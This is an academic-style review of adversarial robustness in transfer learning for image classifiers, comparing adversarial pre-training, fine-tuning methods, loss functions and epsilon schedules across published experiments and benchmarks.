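Arakelyan and colleagues crafted some attacks on sibling models, which started from the same backbone as the target model but were fine-tuned differently. These attacks worked very well when fine-tuning had updated only the target's last layers, and much less well when it had updated all the weights. Not knowing which fine-tuning method the target used reduced attackers' success more than not knowing the target dataset.

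Yet their backbone-only attack, which is very similar to Pulfer and colleagues', reportedly worked well against both kinds of model. Many of their backbones were ResNets, and their target datasets were much smaller than ImageNet. So full fine-tuning can disable old perturbations, but not reliably.

Adversarial fine-tuning also indicates how much each method can change inherited features, because it directly penalizes reliance on non-robust ones. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, applied it to two transformers with standard pre-training. At ε = 8/255, none of the parameter-efficient methods reached 20% accuracy under PGD-10 on Caltech256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both Caltech256 and CIFAR10. Full fine-tuning did best. A CLIP backbone was no better, despite having far more pre-training data.

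If linear probing can't reach 5% even when it trains on attacked images, the frozen features probably contain very little that is robust at that budget. With an adversarially pre-trained backbone, however, linear probing preserves the most inherited robustness. Updating fewer weights preserves more of the backbone's strengths and weaknesses, which may explain why no method is best in every case.

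### Dividing the loss between the backbone and the target data

Both accounts predict that a fine-tuned model will be easy to fool and can explain a fall in robustness during training. But they predict different effects from changing either the backbone or the target data.

A useful test would be to repeat the Caltech256 experiment with two attacks at each checkpoint, one made on the current model and the other on the original backbone. If the backbone's perturbations do more damage as robustness falls, the model is probably relying more on old features. If they do less damage while attacks made on the current model do more, the model has probably developed new weaknesses, though old ones may also have changed too much for the original perturbations to exploit. Kunyang Li and colleagues propose a related test that tracks robustness to adversarial examples made from both source and target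 images.

Separating the effects of pre-training and target data more cleanly would take four models of the same architecture. Two would start from a standard backbone and two from an adversarially pre-trained one. One model in each pair would train on ordinary target images and the other on images altered to keep only their robust features, as in the experiments of Li, Wang and colleagues on different learning methods. All four would get standard fine-tuning with the same method, and the experiment could then be repeated with linear probing, LoRA and full fine-tuning. AutoAttack at several values of ε would measure each model's robustness.

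If the weakness comes from the target data, fine-tuning on altered images should protect even the model with the standard backbone, and fine-tuning on ordinary images should make the model with the robust backbone easy to fool. If it comes from the backbone, changing the backbone should matter much more than changing the images. Suppose the model with the standard backbone and ordinary images loses 80 points of accuracy under attack, and the loss falls to 60 points with altered images and to 20 with a robust backbone. Removing the target data's non-robust features then reduces the loss by 20 points, while changing the backbone reduces it by 60.

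The two reductions needn't add up to the whole loss. A non-robust feature may do harm only when the backbone can already detect it and it also predicts the target labels. If so, removing either source would prevent the same mistakes.

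## Does adversarial pre-training give robustness that survives fine-tuning?

If much of a fine-tuned model's weakness to adversarial attacks comes from its backbone, a more robust backbone should make the fine-tuned model more robust. Adversarial pre-training trains the backbone on attacked source images, so a linear probe on that backbone uses mostly robust features. Full fine-tuning also changes the backbone's weights, which might bring back the non-robust features that adversarial pre-training removed.

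Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 with PGD-10 attacks at ε = 0.5. Adversarial pre-training followed by standard fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 15.70% to 75.44% on Pets and from 1.34% to 66.10% on CIFAR10. The Pets figure exceeds even the from-scratch model's accuracy on clean images (60.62%), so the adversarially pre-trained model's lead on that dataset doesn't depend on how PGD-10 performed against the from-scratch model. AutoAttack would probably lower the adversarially pre-trained models' accuracy too, but it is unclear by how much.

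Clean accuracy fell on most of the seven datasets. On Cars it dropped from 81.25% to 61.87%, a large loss for anyone who doesn't expect attacks.

Adversarial training during fine-tuning doesn't always help. On NICO, it lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. This may be because the training attack was stronger than the test attack, so training reduced accuracy in exchange for protection that the test didn't measure.

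Zhang and colleagues also tried a cheaper-looking alternative, a penalty on the steepness of the feature extractor around the target images. Fine-tuning then minimises

E[ L(g(f(x)), y) + λ · max over x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞ ],

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term rewards correct labels, and the second keeps small changes to the image from moving the embedding far. Finding the worst x′ takes extra gradient steps, as an attack does, but it doesn't need the label.

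The penalty improved robustness, but adversarial training at both stages did better on Cars and Food. The penalty covers only f, so training can lower it just by shrinking the embedding and enlarging the classifier's weights to match. Adversarial training avoids this loophole because its attacks target the whole model's loss.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Early work on adversarially pre-trained backbones looked at clean accuracy as well as robustness. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared them with standard ImageNet backbones on 12 target datasets. With frozen backbones, the robust ones had much higher clean accuracy on CIFAR10 (95.50% against 81.29%) and CIFAR100 (81.16% against 60.08%). After full fine-tuning, the gap on CIFAR100 shrank to three points, and both kinds scored 91.37% on Cars.

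That seems to conflict with the 19-point loss on Cars in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the way the 2020 study chose its backbones may explain the difference. For each dataset, Salman and colleagues picked the architecture and pre-training budget that gave the best clean accuracy. They measured the budget as straight-line distance, and the best values were 3.0 for CIFAR10 and 1.0 for CIFAR100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, a distance of 3.0 is about two colour levels per value, so the backbones that worked best on the other datasets were trained to resist only very faint changes. They may have had little robustness to pass on, and the study didn't measure it.

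Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose two classes differ only in one pixel, by an amount δ. A backbone that has learned to ignore all changes up to ε can't tell them apart if δ is smaller than ε. Car models often differ in small details, which could explain why Cars suffers so much. Enlarged small images suffer less, because each original pixel becomes a block, which makes the differences between classes larger. When Salman and colleagues shrank every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it again, the pre-training budget affected the datasets much more similarly.

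Network size probably matters as well. As width increased, clean accuracy kept rising for robust backbones but levelled off or fell for standard ones. ResNet-18 is small, so its loss of clean accuracy from adversarial pre-training may be close to the worst case.

### Hidden units that respond to fewer features

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why robustness carries over. It assumes that each image contains a few of many possible features, and that the pixels are a rotated, slightly noisy version of the feature list. The pixels are fed into a network with one hidden layer, where each unit computes a weighted sum of them and passes it on only if its magnitude exceeds a threshold.

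A small example shows why the number of features each unit reads matters. Suppose there are four possible features, the correct score is their sum, and an image contains only the first, with strength 1. Network A has four units that each read one feature, while Network B has one unit that reads all four. Every threshold is 0.5, so both networks give the clean image a score of 1.

Now an attacker changes the features by a straight-line distance of 0.2. In network A, the units for the three absent features stay below their thresholds, so the attacker can only weaken the first feature, and the score falls by 0.2. In network B, the one unit is already active, so the attacker can lower all four features by 0.1 each, and the score falls by 0.4. With 100 features in that unit, the score would fall by 2.0 and change sign.

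If an image contains k features and each unit responds to m of them, the extra loss under attack grows like ε√(mk). Standard training doesn't favor m = 1, because many networks whose units respond to several features have nearly the lowest possible clean loss. Xing and colleagues prove that in a network with nearly the lowest possible adversarial loss, almost every unit responds to a single feature. They call this feature purification. After adversarial pre-training, training a new last layer on clean target images gives a network whose extra loss under attack grows only like ε√k, since the attacker can tamper only with features that are present.

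The theory fits Gorton and Lewis's finding that adversarially trained networks pack fewer features into each dimension. It also holds for contrastive pre-training, but the pressure comes only from pairs of unrelated images. The contrastive loss multiplies the features of the two images. When an attacker adds a feature to one image of a matching pair, the product for that feature stays at zero because the other image doesn't contain it. But an unrelated image may well contain the added feature, which makes the two images look more alike than they are.

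The result rests on strong assumptions:

- The target images must combine features into pixels in exactly the same way as the source images.
- Only the last layer is retrained, so the theory covers linear probing but not full fine-tuning.
- The attack must be too weak to switch units on or off.
- For the transfer step, every unit must read exactly one feature, which is slightly more than the theorem about pre-training delivers.

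The negative half of the theory is also weaker than it may sound. Xing and colleagues prove that some networks with the lowest clean loss transfer badly, which leaves open whether standard training finds those networks or better ones. Experiments suggest that it finds bad ones. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, with PGD at 8/255:

| Pre-training | Training of the new last layer | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
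|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, supervised | Standard | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, supervised | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Standard | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |

With a robust backbone, a last layer trained on clean images gets within about seven points of one trained on attacked images. This table tests a change of last layer, not of task, because both stages used CIFAR10. Xing and colleagues report similar results after pre-training on CIFAR100. Their direct evidence for purification is weaker. Each first-layer filter in the adversarially trained network contains fewer colours, but the theory is about hidden units, and nobody can list the "true" features of a photograph to check how many each unit responds to.

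A related theorem in Liu, Huang and colleagues' *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) doesn't need the assumptions about hidden units. Like Nern and colleagues' bound, it limits the extra loss under attack according to how far the attack moves the embedding. If the clean and attacked embeddings have length 1 and cosine similarity s, they are √(2 − 2s) apart. At s = 0.98, that distance is 0.2, so the loss can rise by at most 0.2 times the steepness of the last layer's loss. Adversarial contrastive training raises s without labels, which helps explain why the backbone can be robust on a task it wasn't trained on.

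### Inheriting a rule for weighing features

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a stronger result in a different toy setting. The pre-trained model is a simplified transformer that adapts to a new task by in-context learning. It receives labelled examples of the task along with the image to classify, and its weights never change. The examples are clean, and only the image to classify is attacked.

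Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from one of two bell-shaped clouds, one per class. All tasks share the same average μ and covariance Σ, but every task rotates the inputs in its own random way, so the model has to work out from the examples where the useful directions lie. Without an attack, the best weights for the features are Σ⁻¹μ. Against an attacker who can move the input a fixed distance, the best weights are

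(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where τ grows with the distance the attacker can move.

Suppose two features both point towards the right class, the first with average 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second with average 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Either one alone gives 84% accuracy. The best weights for clean inputs are 1 and 10, because the second feature has little noise. They give 92% clean accuracy, but 2% if an attacker can move the input by 0.5. For that attacker, τ is about 0.96 and the best weights are about 0.51 and 0.10, which lower clean accuracy to 85% but raise accuracy under attack to 69%.

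Kumano proves that a deep enough transformer with adversarial pre-training approaches the second kind of classifier on every new task, with excess error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N examples. A transformer with standard pre-training can't reach that classifier even with unlimited tasks and examples. The inherited preference is therefore a general rule to give little weight to features that are reliable but small.

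The rule transfers well because μ and Σ never change, so a feature that was small in pre-training has an equally small counterpart in every new task. This isn't guaranteed for photographs, as Nern and colleagues' results on greyscale clothing images showed. The proof also doesn't cover the effects of changing the weights through fine-tuning, since in-context learning doesn't change them.

### How much survives a stronger attack?

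For that, the most useful evidence comes from Hua and colleagues, who downloaded two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, that already had adversarial pre-training on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. They then applied six methods of standard fine-tuning and attacked with PGD-10 at 8/255, which is 16 times the budget in the ResNet-18 experiments. One of the methods, visual prompt tuning, freezes the backbone and adds a few learned inputs to each layer. This is the accuracy under attack:

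| Standard fine-tuning method | ViT-B, CIFAR10 | Swin-B, CIFAR10 | ViT-B, Caltech256 | Swin-B, Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 9.57% | 0.92% | 6.41% | 0.16% |
| Adapter | 8.15% | 4.26% | 9.65% | 3.90% |
| LoRA | 21.58% | 13.51% | 6.49% | 1.49% |
| BitFit | 9.35% | 7.06% | 4.09% | 0.79% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 10.22% | 14.62% | 8.96% | 11.50% |
| Linear probing | 19.87% | 21.91% | 32.72% | 47.10% |

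On Caltech256, linear probing keeps at least 20 points more adversarial robustness than any other method, and its clean accuracy is nearly as high. On CIFAR10 it has no clear robustness advantage, and LoRA slightly beats it with ViT-B. Linear probing's clean accuracy on CIFAR10 is also about eight points lower than that of the other methods, probably because frozen ImageNet features suit tiny images less well.

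Every row in the Swin-B column for Caltech256 uses the same backbone and photographs, which helps show whether the weakness comes from the backbone or the target data. The frozen features give 47% accuracy under attack, but full fine-tuning on clean images reduces that to almost zero. Fine-tuning must therefore have destroyed robustness that the backbone already had. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* hypothesizes that models pick up non-robust features as they fit the target data, and this result is better evidence for that than the rise and fall the paper reported for standard backbones.

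BitFit changes few weights, yet it loses almost as much of the robustness from adversarial pre-training as full fine-tuning does. It was among the most robust of the seven methods compared on a standard backbone, so a method that does well on a backbone with little robustness to preserve can still do badly on a robust one.

These results may not contradict the 75.44% that survived full fine-tuning on Pets, because the attacks differ greatly in size. Fine-tuning may remove robustness to changes of eight colour levels but leave robustness to changes of half a level. Nern and colleagues' result is in between, at 38.4% on CIFAR10 for changes of one level (1/255) after full fine-tuning. The three studies also differ in architecture and in where the attack is applied, so they only suggest a trend. Testing one fine-tuned model at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels would settle whether the size of the attack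 explains the difference, with little compute.

Measured robustness on CIFAR10 depends a good deal on whether the attacker changes the image before or after it is enlarged for the model. Hua and colleagues allowed changes only before enlargement, and their linear probes kept about 20% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Nern and colleagues let the attacker alter the enlarged image, and their linear probe kept 16% at only 1/255.

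### Adversarial training at both stages

Standard fine-tuning is the hardest test of inherited robustness. Hua and colleagues also asked whether a robust backbone is still worth having when fine-tuning is adversarial too. For ViT-B on Caltech256, again under PGD-10 at 8/255, it made a large difference:

| Adversarial fine-tuning method | Standard ImageNet backbone | Standard CLIP backbone | Robust ImageNet backbone |
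|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 25.91% | 5.29% | 36.68% |
| Adapter | 10.94% | 6.60% | 46.51% |
| LoRA | 1.07% | 4.86% | 45.16% |
| BitFit | 16.07% | 4.95% | 47.19% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 9.89% | 4.86% | 46.79% |
| Linear probing | 0.50% | 0.54% | 48.22% |

CLIP's extra pre-training data brings no clear benefit here. The ranking of the methods reverses with the robust backbone, and full fine-tuning comes last.

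The advantage depends on the target data, though. On CIFAR10, adversarial full fine-tuning of ViT-B reached 50.45% from the standard backbone and 51.62% from the robust one. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images per class, while Caltech256 had 57 in this experiment. With enough target images, adversarial fine-tuning can apparently produce most of the robustness without a robust backbone, at least when it updates every weight.

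Hua and colleagues then tried to combine the strengths of linear probing and full fine-tuning. A new last layer normally starts with random weights, and the early gradients that pass through it may damage good features. Their method, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), first trains only the last layer on attacked images, then starts adversarial fine-tuning with that layer's trained weights. Across four fine-tuning methods and five datasets, RoLI raised Swin-B's clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and its accuracy under PGD-10 by an average of 2.44 points.

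Full fine-tuning gained the most, with average accuracy under attack rising from 40.04% to 46.25%. More than half of that gain comes from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy under attack rose from 24.79% to 45.57%. But linear probing already reached 45.45% there, and the two models have the same clean accuracy (91.55%) and the same score under AutoAttack. It seems that full fine-tuning changed the linear-probed model very little, or that the checkpoint selected as best came from the very start of training. Stanford Dogs also takes its photographs from ImageNet, so it is hardly a new task for the backbone. Without Stanford Dogs, the average gain for full fine-tuning is about 2.6 points.

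Much of RoLI's benefit may come from starting with any sensible last layer. On Caltech256, starting full fine-tuning from an ordinary linear probe trained on clean images raised the result from 49.13% to 52.85%, while RoLI reached 55.42%.

The dog photographs also show that inherited robustness drops when attacks are larger than those used in pre-training. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the pre-training budget, the linear probe scored 73.5% and Adapter 68.5%. At 8/255, the linear probe fell to 30.9%, while Adapter fell less, to 36.3%. A frozen backbone protects best against attacks of the size it was trained on, and adversarial fine-tuning at a larger budget can extend that protection to larger attacks.

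Hua and colleagues tried to predict when linear probing will be enough by measuring how far it falls short of full fine-tuning in clean accuracy and in robustness. The two gaps had a correlation of 0.90, so if a standard linear probe matches full fine-tuning on clean images, an adversarial linear probe probably matches it under attack. This check is plausible and takes little compute, but the correlation is less certain than it looks, because it treats every pairing of hyperparameter settings as a separate data point and there are only five datasets.

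### Can a training schedule replace a robust backbone?

Some of the failures with standard backbones come from problems during fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) shows that adversarial full fine-tuning of a standard backbone can make almost no progress for most of training. In 50-epoch runs with a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy on clean validation images first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft.

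Their remedy is to keep ε at 0 for 12 epochs, raise it steadily until epoch 37 and then hold it at the target. At 8/255 on Caltech256, this schedule raised a CLIP transformer's accuracy under attack from 7.29% to 33.70%, compared with 26.89% for a supervised ViT on the same schedule. So the claim that CLIP's extra data don't help seems to be wrong for full fine-tuning, where CLIP's features needed ε to rise gradually. It is unknown whether a schedule would also help the parameter-efficient methods, but LoRA's 1.07% on Caltech256 came with a clean accuracy of 1.01%, which suggests that training had failed there too.

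A robust backbone still usually wins. These are accuracies under a ten-step attack at 4/255 after adversarial full fine-tuning, with the better of the fixed and scheduled versions for each entry:

| Backbone | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, standard | 13.20% | 41.69% | 19.10% |
| ViT, robust | 43.30% | 57.93% | 49.30% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 11.10% | 40.02% | 19.30% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 41.80% | 48.83% | 45.80% |
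| ConvNeXt, standard | 38.00% | 61.54% | 57.70% |
| ConvNeXt, robust | 62.00% | 67.11% | 68.40% |
| ConvNeXt, standard CLIP | 50.70% | 52.68% | 74.10% |

Within each architecture, adversarial pre-training on ordinary photographs adds 6 to 31 points. The exception is ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, which scores almost six points higher on Cars with non-adversarial CLIP pre-training than with adversarial pre-training. CLIP's web images probably include many cars with captions that name the car model, so its features may suit this task unusually well. Good features for the target task can evidently make up for a lack of robust ones, if adversarial fine-tuning can make use of them.

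### Robust backbones at web scale

The main obstacle to building a backbone with both advantages has been training time. In the ResNet-18 example that Xing and colleagues cite, adversarial training takes about 20 times as long as standard training. But one organisation can train a model once for many users. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes adversarial pre-training of a large CLIP model on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion captioned web images. To save computation, training began with 112 by 112 pixel images and a two-step attack, and ended with 336 by 336 pixel images and a four-step attack. The run took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

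Large robust backbones also seem to keep more of their general ability. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) examines two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which were adversarially pre-trained on web images and captions, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. They still performed well at zero-shot classification, in which a model matches images to written class names without training on the target dataset. Smaller robust models did worse, but they were trained only on ImageNet, without captions, so scale may not be the reason.

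Making an ordinary CLIP model robust after pre-training takes less compute than adversarial pre-training. The usual method trains the model on attacked images with class labels. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) instead keeps CLIP's original task of matching web images to captions and attacks the images during training. This gave better zero-shot robustness than the usual method. The best version averaged 38.39% accuracy under attack at ε = 1/255 and 55.84% on clean images. However, zero-shot tests involve no fine-tuning on the target data, and in Hua and colleagues' experiments most of the robustness disappeared at that step.

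## Which factors still matter when fine-tuning is adversarial?

Adversarial fine-tuning can overwrite an inherited preference for non-robust features. If two models still differ in robustness afterwards, the difference reflects everything their backbones contributed, including inherited preferences, how well the features suit the target images, and how easily training progresses from that starting point.

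Adversarial fine-tuning experiments take a lot of compute, which limits how well researchers can tune them. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a Swin transformer on Caltech256 for 40 epochs (passes through the training data). Standard full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours, and adversarial full fine-tuning with seven-step PGD took 13.5. Making linear probing adversarial increased its time from 0.71 hours to 11.98, because generating the attacks takes most of the time, even when training updates few weights.

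Starting from a robust backbone may make it possible to fine-tune with a faster attack. Networks trained from scratch against single-step FGSM often suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they learn to resist FGSM but lose nearly all their robustness to PGD. Zhao and Bagchi found no catastrophic overfitting at 4/255 or 8/255 when they started from an adversarially pre-trained Swin. FGSM took about a quarter as long as PGD and reduced robustness by only 0.39 and 1.39 points on average. Full fine-tuning did overfit at 16/255, but linear probing stayed stable even at 32/255. Their from-scratch comparison was a ResNet-50, though, so architecture may explain part of the difference. A Swin with standard pre-training would be a better control.

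### Forty backbones on six small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of starting points. It covers 40 backbones with 5 to 90 million weights, adversarially fine-tuned on Pets, Flowers, Cars, Aircraft, Caltech101 (everyday objects) and Land-Use (satellite images), which have only about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. It uses three fine-tuning protocols, which are full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

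They also compared two losses. Classic adversarial training uses only the attacked images. TRADES instead minimises

L(f(x), y) + β·KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ),

where f(x) is here the model's predicted probabilities, x′ is the attacked image, and KL measures how far the two predictions differ. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second penalises predictions that change under attack. Heuillet and colleagues set β to 1.

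All the training attacks used the ℓ∞ norm at 4/255. The tests produced 7,200 accuracy measurements across five conditions: clean images, attacks under three different norms, and common corruptions such as blur and noise. The tests appear to rotate through AutoAttack's four attacks, using only one on each image. The accuracies under attack are therefore probably too high, although the ranking may still be informative.

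Two scores summarise the results. The sum score adds up a model's 30 accuracies, one for each dataset and test condition, so its maximum is 30. The Borda score ranks configurations (a backbone plus a loss), giving each one a point for every other configuration it beats on each dataset and test condition. With 80 configurations and no ties, the maximum is 30 × 79 = 2,370.

The top-ranked configuration after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning was ConvNeXt-Base with TRADES and supervised pre-training on ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes. Its Borda score of 2,281 means that it ranked above about 76 of the 79 other configurations in a typical test. Its sum score of 19.79 corresponds to a mean accuracy of 66%.

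### Architecture and size

Larger networks did better. The best mean accuracy was 53% among small networks, 55% among medium ones and 66% among large ones. This fits the capacity hypothesis, but larger networks also tend to have higher clean accuracy, which counts towards both scores.

Among the large networks, convolutional networks and hybrids of convolution and attention outperformed attention-based networks on average. With the same CLIP pre-training data and TRADES fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-Base reached a mean accuracy of 65%, compared with 43% for ViT-Base. But two other attention-based networks, EVA02-Base and Swin-Base, ranked sixth and eighth out of 80. The low average for attention-based networks comes largely from the plain ViTs, so it may be weak evidence about attention in general.

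Hybrid networks were also the most consistent. The average rank correlation between their results under different test conditions was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for attention-based networks and 0.74 for convolutional ones.

Heuillet and colleagues conclude that adversarial pre-training gains relatively little from scale. From medium to large networks, the mean Borda score rose by 12% for adversarially pre-trained backbones, 43% for supervised ones and 80% for those self-supervised on images alone. Borda scores measure ranking, not accuracy, and two of these figures depend heavily on which backbones each group contains.

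The 80% figure is based on classifying a DINO ViT-Base as medium, although the paper lists it elsewhere as large. Moving it to the large group reduces the gain to about 42%, close to the supervised figure.

The 12% figure averages two opposite results. Adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXts improved by 32% from Tiny to Base, compared with 13% for ConvNeXts with standard pre-training on the same 1,000-class ImageNet. But the adversarially pre-trained ViT-Base did worse than the smaller DeiT-Small, which has a very similar design. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence that adversarial pre-training stops helping in larger networks.

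### Adversarial pre-training against more data

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best adversarially pre-trained backbone ranked only ninth. All five such backbones had seen only the 1,000-class ImageNet, while many of their rivals had seen far more data. A fairer comparison uses backbones with the same architecture and source dataset. These are the mean accuracies over all 30 tests, using the better of the two losses for each backbone:

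| Architecture | Standard pre-training | Adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT-Base | 41.7% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 39.3% |
| DeiT-Small | 28.0% | 44.0% |

Adversarial pre-training helped DeiT-Small and ResNet-50 a great deal, hardly changed ConvNeXt-Base, and seems to have hurt ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-Base. It isn't obvious why robust features would harm ViT-Base by 11 points but help DeiT-Small by 16. Tuning may explain the difference, since every configuration had 140 minutes for its hyper-parameter search and slower networks therefore got fewer attempts.

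More source data helped ConvNeXt-Base much more than adversarial pre-training did. Moving from the 1,000-class ImageNet to ImageNet-22k raised its mean accuracy from 54.7% to 66.0%, but lowered ConvNeXt-Tiny's from 52.0% to 50.2%. ConvNeXt-Base reached only 56.7% when it was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k and then on the smaller ImageNet. Because results vary this much between closely related backbones, a gap of a few points between two configurations probably doesn't mean much.

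Heuillet and colleagues also suggest using a different loss for adversarial fine-tuning than for adversarial pre-training. On five of the six datasets, the best configuration with an adversarially pre-trained backbone had switched losses. But the backbones in all five had been pre-trained with classic adversarial training, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which also did better overall with the other backbones. The reported p-value of 0.041 also looks wrong, since if switching and not switching were equally likely to win on each dataset, switching would have an 11% chance of winning on at least five of six.

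### Short fine-tuning and linear probing

Adversarially pre-trained backbones took the top three places under both 5-epoch full fine-tuning and linear probing. This makes sense because fine-tuning has less opportunity in these settings to build robust features of its own. Each weight update used about 1,000 images, so 5 epochs gave the model only five updates on Flowers and about 35 on Cars.

Even the top three had mean accuracies of only 20% to 26% after 5 epochs and 23% to 30% after linear probing, less than half the 66% the best model reached after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. By sum score, the adversarially pre-trained backbones still came first under both protocols, but standard backbones took second to fourth place in linear probing.

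The Borda score can also rank useless models too high. In linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES ranked tenth with a mean accuracy of 1.8%, almost exactly chance level for these six datasets. As with the decline ratio, a model that gives the same answer to every image looks robust, and under the Borda score it outranks models whose accuracy falls to zero.

Linear probing with TRADES predicted the 50-epoch ranking better than 5-epoch full fine-tuning did, so Heuillet and colleagues recommend it as a way to shortlist backbones with little compute. It may not save much, though, since adversarial linear probing took 89% as long as adversarial full fine-tuning in Zhao and Bagchi's timings.

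### Suboptimal transfer

Some standard backbones do badly because they barely begin to learn the task during adversarial fine-tuning. Ngnawé and colleagues call this suboptimal transfer, meaning that clean accuracy is far below what standard fine-tuning of the same backbone would give. With Swin and ViT on five datasets, clean accuracy fell by as much as 14% at a perturbation size of only 1/255 and by at least 10% at 4/255. In the worst cases, it was below 5%.

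They found that accuracy starts to rise much later under a stronger attack, and that the longer this delay, the lower the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9. That correlation is partly built in, because some models never passed the 5% accuracy threshold that marks the end of the delay, so a long delay and a low final accuracy can reflect the same failure.

A toy example shows how an attack can stall training. Suppose a backbone has one useful feature, which equals +1 when it points to the right class, and the new classifier multiplies it by a weight w. At the full budget, an attacker can shift the feature by 1.5, from +1 to −0.5. The loss under attack is log(1 + e^(0.5w)), which rises as w increases above zero, so the best choice is w = 0, where the classifier ignores the image and guesses. At a quarter of the budget, the feature falls only to +0.625. The loss is log(1 + e^(−0.625w)),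 which falls as w grows, so the classifier learns to use the feature. Training can then make the feature more robust as the attack gets stronger.

When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned Swin on Cars with a fixed ε, the clean and adversarial losses stayed nearly equal for the first 20 epochs and were hard to reduce. ConvNeXt on Aircraft at 8/255 ended with 1.6% clean accuracy and 1.5% under attack. Guessing would give 1%. One would expect both results from a model that gives nearly the same answer to every image.

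The remedy from the previous section starts with clean images and raises ε gradually. At 4/255, it improved clean accuracy for all 30 pairings of six backbones and five datasets, though accuracy under attack fell in 9 of them. At 8/255, it improved accuracy under attack in 28 of the 30. For the few Swin models also tested with AutoAttack, accuracy after training with this schedule was at most 1.2 points lower than under the simpler attack, so these gains don't seem to come from a weak test.

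The details of the schedule matter a lot. These are results for Swin on Cars, with 50 epochs of training and a final ε of 4/255:

| Epochs without attacks | Epoch when ε reaches 4/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed ε) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 37 (the recommended schedule) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

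Increasing the attack strength gradually is essential, because jumping straight from clean images to the full attack at epoch 12 ruined the model. Starting and finishing the increase earlier than the recommended schedule raised accuracy under attack by about five points but lowered accuracy on clean images by about four.

A robust backbone can provide better features and easier training, and the schedule also helps separate these two benefits. On Aircraft, a standard ConvNeXt reached 4.5% accuracy under attack at 4/255 with a fixed ε and 38.0% with the schedule, while an adversarially pre-trained one reached 62.0%. The schedule therefore closed 58% of the gap. Across four architectures on Aircraft and Cars, it closed between 21% and 58%. On Caltech256, where training had not stalled as badly, it closed almost none.

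TRADES may avoid some of the same trouble because its first term trains the model to classify clean images correctly from the start. In the 40-backbone benchmark, the small hybrid network CoaT-Tiny reached a mean accuracy of 53% with TRADES but only 20% with classic adversarial training. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one could do so by recording when clean accuracy starts to rise under each loss.

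### Is adversarial pre-training necessary?

Hua and colleagues concluded that a robust backbone is necessary, but the best robust backbone in the benchmark ranks ninth after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different metrics. Hua and colleagues looked mainly at accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. In the benchmark, ℓ∞ attacks account for only a fifth of the score, while clean images and corruptions together account for two fifths.

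Ngnawé and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They also report expected robustness, which is accuracy averaged over every ε from zero to the target:

expected robustness = (1/ε_target) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_target.

On Cars, the adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt led the standard one with scheduling by 10.7 points at 4/255, but by only 2.8 points in expected robustness. On Caltech256, the leads were 5.7 and 1.3 points. Most of the robust backbone's advantage appears only near the full budget, so a score that gives weight to clean images will understate it.

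Perturbation size matters too, partly because strong attacks stall training. With a fixed ε on Caltech256, the adversarially pre-trained ConvNeXt's lead over the standard backbone grew from 5.6 points at 4/255 to 15.9 at 8/255. When the standard backbone used the ε schedule, the lead at 8/255 fell to 8.1 points. A better training procedure can therefore provide part of the benefit of robust features at 8/255.

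The fine-tuning methods also differ in how much of the network they can change. Hua and colleagues' case that robust pre-training is necessary is strongest for linear probing and parameter-efficient methods. The benchmark's results for linear probing and 5-epoch fine-tuning also support it, but the ninth-place result comes from the protocol that updates every weight for 50 epochs.

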